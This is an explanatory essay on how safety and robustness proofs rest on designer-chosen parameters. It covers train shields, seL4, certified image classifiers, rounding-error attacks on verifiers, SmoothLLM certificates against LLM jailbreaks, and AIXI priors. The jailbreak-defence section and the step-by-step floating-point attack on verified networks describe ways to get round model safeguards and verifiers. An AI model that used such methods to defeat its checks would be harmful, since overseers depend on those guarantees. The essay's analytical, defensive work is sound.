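### Proofs that leave the numbers open

Engineers can also leave a parameter as a letter and prove the theorem for all its values at once. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, begin with a train at position x, moving at speed v, that must stop before it passes a point e. It can accelerate at a rate A or brake at a rate B, and its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The train needs v²/2B metres to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the train could do so for T seconds and still stop in time:

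x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e.

The proof that the train never passes e covers all positive values of A, B and T. If the train is moving at 20 metres per second, and A and B are both 1 metre per second squared, the controller needs 241 metres of free track before it can accelerate when T is 1 second, and 284 metres when T is 2 seconds. A larger T requires more free track, but the train is safe either way.

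Feng and colleagues use rules like this as shields. A shield checks each action that an untrusted controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones with a safe action such as braking. If the designer doesn't know how steep the track is, they have to assume the worst slope everywhere, which makes the train slow. Feng and colleagues instead add another letter to the rule for an upper bound on the slope's effect. The designer proves in advance that the train is safe for every value of this bound, as long as the bound holds. As the train runs, the shield estimates the bound from noisy measurements, and a tighter bound lets the train brake later.

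No estimate from noisy measurements is certain. If the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the true value is at most the reading plus 5.6σ, except with probability ε ≈ 10⁻⁸. Averaging n readings divides this margin by √n. But earlier readings come from other places on the track, so the shield must also allow for how much the slope may have changed since then.

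The designer sets a total failure probability for the whole run, and the shield treats it as a budget. It subtracts the ε of each new estimate from the budget and skips an estimate if too little is left. The probability that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the εs, so the train is safe for the whole run, however long, with a probability of at least 1 minus the initial budget. Once the budget runs out, the shield makes no more statistical estimates, but the guarantee still holds.

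This guarantee is uniform because it holds for every budget between 0 and 1. How the shield divides the budget also has little effect on the margins. Assigning a budget of 10⁻⁷ to a single estimate gives a margin of about 5.2σ, and dividing it equally among ten gives each a margin of about 5.6σ.

A separate program, which can learn from experience, decides when to use the budget and which readings to average. It can check which readings are available but not their values. Otherwise it could take ten readings and keep only the most favourable, which would invalidate the calculation of ε. For the same reason, the shield never reuses a reading in a later decision.

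Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated tasks: two involving trains, one with a robot crossing a river at night, and one with an aircraft avoiding another aircraft. With a shield, none of the systems crashed in training or testing. Without one, the aircraft crashed 987 times in an average training run and 25 times in testing afterwards. The shielded aircraft performed almost as well as the unshielded one, with an average score of 6.6 compared with 6.7. With a shield that could not learn from measurements, the aircraft's score fell to 4.5, and the robot never learned to cross the river.

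The absence of crashes is encouraging, but it can't confirm failure probabilities this small. The aircraft's budget was 10⁻⁷ per episode, and a training run of 400,000 steps contains 10,000 episodes of the maximum length. A system that crashed once in a million episodes would probably also have completed the run without a crash. The evidence for the 10⁻⁷ figure is the theorem, which depends on its assumptions about the sensor, the track and the controller.

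### Settings that are really assumptions

The designer enters σ and T, like the budget, and the proof covers all their values. But σ and T describe the real sensor and controller, so the entered values can be wrong. If the sensor's standard deviation is twice what the designer entered, a margin meant to be 5.6 standard deviations is only 2.8. An estimate from a single reading then fails about once in 400 readings instead of once in 100 million.

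An error in T can be just as serious. Suppose the designer enters 1 second, but the computer is overloaded and takes 2. The train may start to accelerate with 241 metres of track left and travel 284 metres before it stops, which is 43 metres too far. The theorem is true for every T, but it applies to this train only if the real delay is never longer than the value of T in the program.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware. Its developers have proved that its C code meets its specification, and their *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take for granted. The list includes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts and stays within its operating conditions.

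Some of these assumptions look like ordinary purchasing or configuration decisions. For example, the proofs assume that any device that can write directly to memory behaves properly, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. Anyone who adds such a device has to verify its driver as well. According to the seL4 page on the proofs, some properties are also proved only for certain processors and configurations, so changing a setting may leave the user without a proof that applies.

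The developers have proved that seL4 keeps programs from leaking secrets to each other through the kernel's stored data, but the proof does not cover leaks through timing. One program can sometimes learn what another has been doing by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. To prevent this, the kernel has to clear the traces that each program leaves in the processor. Sison (2026) reports that the researcher Ge examined x86 and two Arm platforms and found that none had an operation for clearing many of these traces, so the kernel could not close some of the leaks. Ge found that padding helped, where the kernel waits so that an operation always appears to take the same time. But padding works fully only if the padded time is at least as long as the slowest case, which also depends on the hardware.

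The seL4 developers also assume that the axioms of their logic are consistent, much as the designer of a guard sentence assumes that ZFC is consistent. They tell readers to worry instead about the assumptions about hardware and low-level code, because those are much more likely to cause problems.

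## The perturbation size in certified machine learning

The developers of seL4 proved that their kernel meets a specification of what it must do. Image classifiers have no comparable specification, because nobody can state exactly which arrays of pixels show a cat. Researchers who verify classifiers therefore try to prove the weaker claim that no small change to a given image alters the label the classifier assigns it. If they succeed, the classifier is certifiably robust at that image. "Small" means no larger than a radius ε, and the designer chooses both ε and the way to measure the size of a change.

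This research responds to the 2013 discovery that an attacker can make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice.

In symbols, a classifier f is certifiably robust at an image x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. Three measures of distance are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
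- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change.

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker brighten or darken each pixel by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

### Bounding the network's outputs

One way to get a certificate is to calculate how far the network's outputs can move. Suppose a tiny network looks at two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and calculates

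h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.6), score = 2h₁ − h₂.

The classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive, and here the score is 0.5. If each pixel can change by up to 0.05, then x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25. That makes h₁ at least 0.2 and h₂ at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.2 and the answer is always "cat".

At ε = 0.1 the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.1, so there is no certificate. But the answer is still always "cat", because the true score never falls below 0.1. The calculation combines two worst cases that can't happen together, because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, whereas h₂ is largest when both are high. This method, called interval bound propagation, never certifies an unsafe radius, but it can miss safe ones. Here it certifies the image up to a radius of about 0.083, although the answer is safe up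 to 0.125.

Exact methods would find the 0.125, but they are too slow for large networks. Another approach limits how fast the score can change. If a change of size r moves the score by at most L × r, a score of s certifies every radius below s/L. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to networks with a billion parameters.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and uses the network to label each one. It doesn't analyse the network itself. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution, and the designer chooses its standard deviation, σ.

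Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

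If 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat", the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28σ. That is 0.32 when σ is 0.25 and 0.64 when σ is 0.5.

The proof uses the worst case: of all the networks that would label 90% of the noisy copies "cat", it takes one whose majority answer changes after the smallest move. That network has a straight boundary between "cat" and "dog", 1.28σ away from the image, and the attacker moves the image directly towards it. When the image reaches the boundary, half of its noisy copies fall on each side and the majority is about to change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the network.

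Raising σ makes the copies harder to recognise, so p_A falls. In the example, σ = 0.5 gives a larger radius than σ = 0.25 only if p_A stays above 74%. Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 67% of unaltered ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 0.25, it was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. Certifying a radius of 3 required σ = 1 and succeeded for only 12%. These differences give a designer reasons to choose between 0.25 and 1, but hardly any reason to prefer 0.25 to 0.26.

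The program can only estimate p_A from a sample, so each certificate has a small probability δ of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues set δ to 0.001 and used 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. Making δ a thousand times smaller, or one in a million, reduces that radius by about 5%, to about 3.6σ, so the choice of δ matters little.

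### Where the standard radii come from

Most researchers test their classifiers at the same few radii. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the usual ℓ∞ radii are 2/255 and 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses both. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.25 for ℓ2.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allow very different changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers. Within the ℓ2 radius, an attacker who changes all the numbers equally can change each by only about 1/255, but an attacker who changes a single number can change it by 0.25, or about 64/255. Within the ℓ∞ radius, an attacker can change every number by up to 8/255.

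The mathematics often determines which measure researchers use. Cohen and colleagues proved that if all we know about a network is how it labels the noisy copies, then normally distributed noise protects against exactly the changes within an ℓ2 ball. The ball's shape comes from the noise, not from what attackers do or what people notice.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) says the convention of a fixed radius began as a toy problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wanted a test that was easy to score. If a small enough change never alters what an image shows, all the images around a test image share its correct label, and nobody has to label them by hand. They hoped that solutions would carry over to more realistic problems, but Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, say this has not happened.

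A shared radius makes results comparable, but the choice of radius can change which method scores higher. *LipNeXt* compares two earlier classifiers, SLL and AOL, on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. At the smallest radius, SLL is correct and certified for 64.8% of images and AOL for 64.0%. At the largest, 108/255, AOL scores higher, with 49.0% to SLL's 47.1%.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by reporting the largest radius at which they can certify each image. The canaries paper does this on a grid from 0 to 16/255, so readers can apply whatever limit they like. But readers can't undo the choice of radius in training. The classifier in that test was trained on examples with a target radius of 8/255, and another radius would have produced a different network.

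Gilmer and colleagues object mainly that the standard radii match no real attacker. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers won't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Researchers often give the example of a vandal who alters a stop sign imperceptibly to confuse self-driving cars, but knocking the sign over would be easier.

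They also tested a classifier that researchers had trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed only the background, leaving each digit and a narrow border around it intact. The digits stayed easy to read, but the classifier misclassified every image. Drawing a random line across an image also caused an error, typically within six attempts. These changes were far larger than 0.3, so they didn't contradict the robustness claim, but they show that it covers few of the changes an attacker could make.

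Many defences also cause more mistakes on ordinary images, and an attacker can exploit those by submitting unaltered images until one fails. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. He thought a rare error can be more dangerous than a common one if attackers can find it easily and use it repeatedly. A designer should estimate how often attackers will appear and decide on that basis whether to use a defence. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network was the better choice if attackers made up at least 7.1% of the traffic and kept their perturbations within the assumed radius.

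That reply gives a reason to accept some loss of accuracy, but it holds only if attackers stay within ε. No value of ε would be right for most of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe, because pixel distance doesn't limit what those attackers can do.

### When a small change alters what the image shows

Unlike a search depth, which can only be too small, a radius can also be too large. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, every image is within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of a plain grey square. A classifier certified at ε = 0.5 on a picture of a 3 would have to label the grey square "3". It could not also be certified at that radius on a picture of a 5, because it would then have to label the same square "5".

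At perturbation sizes well below 0.5, an attacker can make a small change to a 3 so that any person would see a 5, while a certified classifier must still answer "3". Researchers call this an invariance attack. It exploits a classifier's failure to respond to a change that matters, and ordinary networks are vulnerable too. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reported that the content of almost any image can be altered without changing a network's internal activity.

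Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues later carried out such attacks within the standard radii in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). For each MNIST test image, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved the test image towards that image as far as ε allowed. Forty people labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the label changed for 21 of 100 images, or for 14 by the paper's stricter count.

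*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to ε = 0.4 and to a certified classifier. The program altered 100 images, and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. Each of the 40 people saw 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

| Radius (ℓ∞) | Program changed the label | Researcher changed the label |
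|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The certified classifier was proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any changes an attacker made within ε = 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was valid, but it treated the original label as correct for every image within ε, and at ε = 0.4 that label is often wrong.

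Other defences had the same weakness. At ε = 0.3, among images for which people had changed their answer, an undefended network matched their new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues found that agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and that even networks trained at less than 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one.

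Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing a distance measure that solves this problem is as hard as the original classification task. Such a measure would have to place every picture of a 3 closer to all other 3s than to any 5. With that measure and one labelled example of each digit, a program could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

Networks trained on images that the program had rotated and shifted agreed with people more often, though still less often than the undefended network when the training radius was large. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest setting radii more carefully and note that one radius may not suit a whole dataset because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

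The standard radii for photographs are still smaller than the changes that cause this trouble. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255, reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. They also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph with an ℓ2 change of 19, while Cohen and colleagues certified radii of up to 3. The MNIST results are therefore a warning against simply raising ε, but they don't show that certificates at 8/255 are wrong.

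A certificate of any radius can still protect a wrong label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a smoothed classifier that ignores the image and returns the same label for 75% of noisy copies. It gets a certificate of radius about 0.67σ for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered may also get a certificate for its false label. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing how far they must move an image before its label can change. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

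Progress at the standard radii has slowed. On CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, the distillation paper improves on the best earlier results for comparable networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points. *LipNeXt* reports that adding training data and enlarging the network further continued to raise accuracy on unaltered images but lowered certified accuracy. On the full ImageNet, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a classifier that is correct on 72.3% of unaltered images, and both correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 on 32.7%.

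### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

Proofs that bound a network's outputs usually treat its arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. With the common single-precision format, a computer evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0, because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to break certificates from an exact verifier. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and set ε to 0.1 and 2/255. Their attack has three steps:

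1. Darken an image until the verifier only just certifies it. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth would make the verifier refuse.
2. Within ε of that image, find the altered image that comes closest to getting a different label.
3. Add random changes of about two ten-millionths to the pixels, staying within ε, until rounding errors alter the label.

They tried this on 32 images from each dataset, with five standard ways of running the network on ordinary and graphics processors. Of the 320 attempts, 82 produced an image that the verifier had ruled out, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The most vulnerable method, a fast one with larger rounding errors, failed for 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

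Jia and Rinard reject the obvious repair of adding a small safety margin, such as verifying at ε = 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the error is smaller than the margin. Someone who designs the network can also make the error larger by multiplying the network's scores by a huge constant. CROWN, a conservative verifier, did better against their attack on MNIST, certifying 29 of the 32 original images and none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard built a network to deceive CROWN, they broke its certificate with all five ways of running the network.

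They suggest making the rounding harmless instead. Suppose the signals inside a network are multiples of s₀ and its weights are multiples of s₁. Every exact result is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computer's error is at most E, and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, then rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. With E = 0.001, for example, s₀ = s₁ = 0.05 is enough, since 0.0025 is greater than 0.002. E can be a generous overestimate, so the designer doesn't need to know the error precisely, but the method does make the network coarser.

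*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that more careful arithmetic in the verifier is not enough. If the verifier calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it correctly gets 1, but a computer that adds the same numbers as 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0, even in double precision. Graphics processors divide sums among many units and may add the parts in a different order each time. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculation and change their answers accordingly. All the verifiers they tested wrongly certified such networks.

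They recommend verifying the network as it will actually run, and mention fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error, as a promising option. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on a limit on how fast the score can change. Without such measures, a certificate depends on an assumption about the hardware, much as the seL4 proofs do.

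### Certificates for language models

Smoothing does not carry over directly to text. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, a language model reads words or parts of words from a fixed list, and adding a little normally distributed noise to one of them has no clear meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that read both images and text, but its certificates cover only changes to the image. Standard smoothing can also need hundreds of thousands of answers per input, which large models are slow to produce.

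SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states in full, assumes that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k characters of the attacker's text change.

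Suppose N is 10 and each copy has an 80% chance of changing at least k of those characters. The probability that at least half the copies resist the jailbreak is then at least 99.4%. But *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that the success rate of real jailbreaks falls gradually as more characters change, rather than dropping to zero at a definite k. If a jailbreak still works 20% of the time after k changes, each copy's guaranteed chance of resisting it is only 64%, and the guarantee for at least half the copies falls to about 89%.

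The paper replaces the original assumption with one that allows for this remaining success rate, which the defender estimates from known attacks. This makes the certificate more realistic, but a new kind of jailbreak may have a different rate. Choosing k therefore means making a claim about attacks that nobody may have seen yet. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a more general analysis, covering any defence of this type, including for models whose inner workings are secret.

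Counting characters has the same weakness as counting pixels. Adding the three-letter word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

### Two margins that fail together

In Jia and Rinard's attack, the network could withstand any change within ε if the arithmetic was exact, and rounding alone did not alter its answer to the original image. It failed when the attacker combined such a change with rounding. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026) prove in *CAGE* that this can happen whenever a designer checks two sources of error separately.

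The example is an AI agent that approves payments. It receives a record with a risk score of 0.46, labeled as coming from a credit check. The rules allow approval if a credit-check score is at most q = 0.60. The limit for a sanctions screen is stricter by Δ = 0.08, at 0.52. The true score may differ from the recorded one by up to ε = 0.10, and the label may be out of date, in which case the score came from the sanctions screen.

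- If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below 0.60.
- If only the label is wrong, the score of 0.46 is below 0.52.
- If both are wrong, the score may be 0.56 when the limit is 0.52, and the agent should not approve the payment.

One check passes any score up to q − ε = 0.50, and the other passes any score up to q − Δ = 0.52. To be safe against both errors at once, a score must be at most q − Δ − ε = 0.42, so scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50 pass both checks but are unsafe. This gap is 0.08 wide, which equals Δ, the smaller error. In general, the gap equals the smaller error because the stricter check already allows for the larger one.

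Choosing ε more carefully for the first check would not reveal this, because 0.10 is the right allowance for errors in the score. The CAGE program instead checks the full range of scores for every label the record might really have. It sends the payment at 0.46 to a person rather than approving it.

Similar gaps exist in real rules. The income limits for French social housing differ between zones by €5,029 to €34,543. Delattre and colleagues generated cases close to these limits and found 1,773 that were safe against each error separately but not against both at once. A program that checked only the record it was given approved all of them, while CAGE approved none. Because CAGE is this cautious, it could approve only 57% of a set of real card transactions without a person.

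Delattre and colleagues also had a better reason for their ε than most researchers have for 8/255. They introduced faults into the software that assembles the records, 4,000 times for each kind of fault, and measured how far the scores moved. For the kinds of fault that CAGE is meant to cover, the 95th percentile of the errors ranged from 0.079 to 0.095, so they set ε to 0.10.

The measurement holds only while the records are fresh. For records about the same card, the 95% value passed 0.10 after about ten seconds. As Delattre and colleagues allowed older records, the share of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, although CAGE made no mistakes when the error stayed within ε. If a designer copies the value 0.10 without the ten-second limit, the theorem is still valid but may not apply to the records the system is using.

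## The choice of prior and of reference machine

Delattre and colleagues could measure ε because they knew which faults to introduce. A system that has to learn how unfamiliar surroundings behave needs a prior over all the ways they might behave. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964 that gives some weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express, and more to simpler ones. To measure simplicity, the designer has to choose a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Infinitely many machines qualify, and nobody has found a decisive reason to prefer one.

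### Weighting hypotheses by program length

Suppose the system observes a sequence of bits, with a 0 each time the cart's brakes hold and a 1 each time they fail. A hypothesis is a program that produces such a sequence, or that gives a probability for each next bit. Its complexity K is the length in bits of the shortest equivalent program on the chosen machine, and its prior weight is 2⁻ᴷ. A hypothesis with K = 10 gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with K = 20 gets about one in a million.

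*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives a description of the prior that is equivalent up to a constant factor. If the machine's program is generated by coin flips, the prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine's output starts with that sequence. Ten flips produce any particular 10-bit program with probability 1 in 1,024.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this prior "not an arbitrary choice", because mathematicians can motivate it from first principles. Those principles support the form 2⁻ᴷ, but K has no value until someone chooses a reference machine.

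The choice of reference machine can change a string's probability enormously. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string s of a million random bits. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Müller then defines a second machine that prints s if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is also universal, but on it s has a probability of more than one half.

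### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The invariance theorem limits how far two machines can disagree. For any universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof relies on U being able to run any program, including a translator for V's programs. Putting the translator in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, and c is the translator's length. In Müller's example, c is 1 in one direction and about a million in the other.

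The theorem has a useful consequence for prediction. Suppose the shortest program for the true sequence has K bits, and the system always predicts the bit to which it assigns the higher probability.

1. The true program alone contributes 2⁻ᴷ to the prior probability of whatever the system has seen so far, so that probability never falls below 2⁻ᴷ.
2. The same probability is at most the product of the probabilities that the system gave to each bit just before seeing it.
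3. Whenever the system guesses wrong, it gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so each wrong guess at least halves the product.
4. More than K wrong guesses would take the product below 2⁻ᴷ, so there are at most K.

If K is 5,000 on one machine, the system makes at most 5,000 wrong guesses, however long it runs. Switching to a machine that needs a 1,000-bit translator raises the limit to 6,000. Over a billion predictions, that adds at most one error per million. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) states the general rule that a mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's prior weight. Bounds on harm depend in a similar way on the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

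The number of errors on a computable sequence is therefore finite for every universal machine, but its size depends on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) defends a theory built on this prior by counting a claim as one of the theory's predictions only if it holds for every universal machine. The defence is consistent, but it excludes nearly every forecast of a particular event. Under this rule, the theory can predict that the errors will eventually stop, but not that the brakes will probably hold next time.

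The bound also doesn't limit when the errors happen. Suppose the brakes have held 10,000 times, and compare the program "print 0 forever" with "print 0 for 10,000 stops, then print 1". Both programs predicted every observation so far, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. On an ordinary machine the second program is longer, because it has to contain the number 10,000, but on some machines it is shorter. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, which are green if already observed and blue otherwise. If the wrong program has more weight, the system makes one mistake before correcting itself, which is well within the bound but can destroy the cart.

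Hutter accepts that predictions "can be arbitrary" for sequences shorter than a typical translator, and recommends putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the new data. This helps on any reasonable machine, because a program that already contains the laws of friction needs extra bits to make an exception for the brakes at stop 10,001. It doesn't help on a machine designed to encode that exception in very few bits.

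### How large the constant is

Andrei Kolmogorov, who introduced K independently of Solomonoff, doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily. He expected reasonable candidates to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin, who later designed a specific machine, thought the difference might be no more than several tens of bits. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, suggest 10,000 to 100,000 bits, by a rough analogy with early home computers, on which a compiler for a language such as Pascal took up several kilobytes. Hutter would still call a constant of 2³⁰ reasonable, but a limit of that size on wrong guesses allows about a billion of them.

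Bauwens and colleagues also describe a use of K in which even tens of bits matter. Someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, and we want to know whether the result is too regular to be chance. A fair coin gives every sequence probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so they multiply this by 2ᴷ to allow for the number of equally simple sequences. If K is 950, the product is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, which is overwhelming evidence against a fair coin. On a reference machine that adds 50 bits to K, the product is 1 and the evidence disappears. They see no practical hope of using any one complexity function as a standard of statistical proof in court.

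### Why acting is harder than predicting

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It has a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a standard for other agents.

A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, because of this difference, the invariance theorem protects predictors but not agents from a bad choice of reference machine.

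Their main example is the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow any computable policy π. Suppose a delivery cart can take route A, which yields an average reward of 0.2, or route B, which yields 0.9, and let π be "always take A". Start from an ordinary mixture of environments, ξ. Then add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, for some small ε such as 0.1. (Here ε is only a number in the construction, not a radius.)

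- ν therefore has about 91% of the total weight. While the cart takes A, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so its share stays at 91% however long the cart runs.
- Once the agent has learned what A yields, it expects about 0.2 from staying on A.
- It expects at most 0.09 from trying B, because it gives a 91% probability to getting nothing and no environment can pay more than 1.

So the agent always takes A and never finds out that B is better. It would depart from π only if the expected reward from A fell to about 0.1 or less.

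Leike and Hutter calculate that running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is about 4 here. A change that adds about 4 to the limit on a predictor's errors can therefore make an agent lose most of its reward forever, even though it predicts what happens on its own route extremely well throughout. In another of their examples, AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than random guessing. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the threat of later punishment has no effect and it predicts well.

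The indifference prior works on an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. On the altered machine, the first m bits of every program are a scrambling key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine reverses the agent's action before passing it to the environment. All keys are equally likely, so under this prior the environment receives random actions whatever the agent does, and every policy has the same expected reward. Ordinary programs become m bits longer, so a change of 1,000 bits is enough to make every action look equally good to an agent that lives for 1,000 steps.

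Theorists had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever reference machine it uses, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any two policies that act differently after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The second policy does worse there, so it can't dominate the first. Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the reference machine, but it is an empty guarantee because even an agent that does nothing has it.

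The machine also determines how intelligent an agent appears. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. But suppose the measure gives 99.9% of its weight to an environment where the first action decides between a reward of 1 forever and 0 forever. Every policy then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, and whoever sets up the measure can make AIXI's first action the one that leads to 0. Leike and Hutter also show that, for some machine, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that under a bad universal prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

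More exploration removes much of this dependence. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp sometimes acts only to learn, and its average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero for every reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Both guarantees hold only in the long run, for any prior that gives some weight to the true environment.

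For safety, however, exploration may be worse than the problem it solves. BayesExp has to take actions that it already rates as likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Both agents can also satisfy the definition of success after falling into a trap, because once nothing can improve the reward, doing badly is optimal. Leike's stronger result, which limits the total reward lost along the way, requires an environment in which the agent can recover from its mistakes, so it doesn't apply to a cart that can't recover after running off the track.

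### The search for a natural machine

If some machine were the natural one, the designer would have a reason to use it. Hutter early on suggested accepting only machines with a short translator on a standard reference machine, and one could also require a short translator in the other direction. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. The restriction may also exclude little, because a dogmatic machine's translator has to describe the reference machine, the policy and ε, which need not take many bits for a simple policy. Bauwens and colleagues' estimate suggests a limit of tens of thousands of bits for ordinary programming languages, and that limit would probably admit a dogmatic machine for "do nothing".

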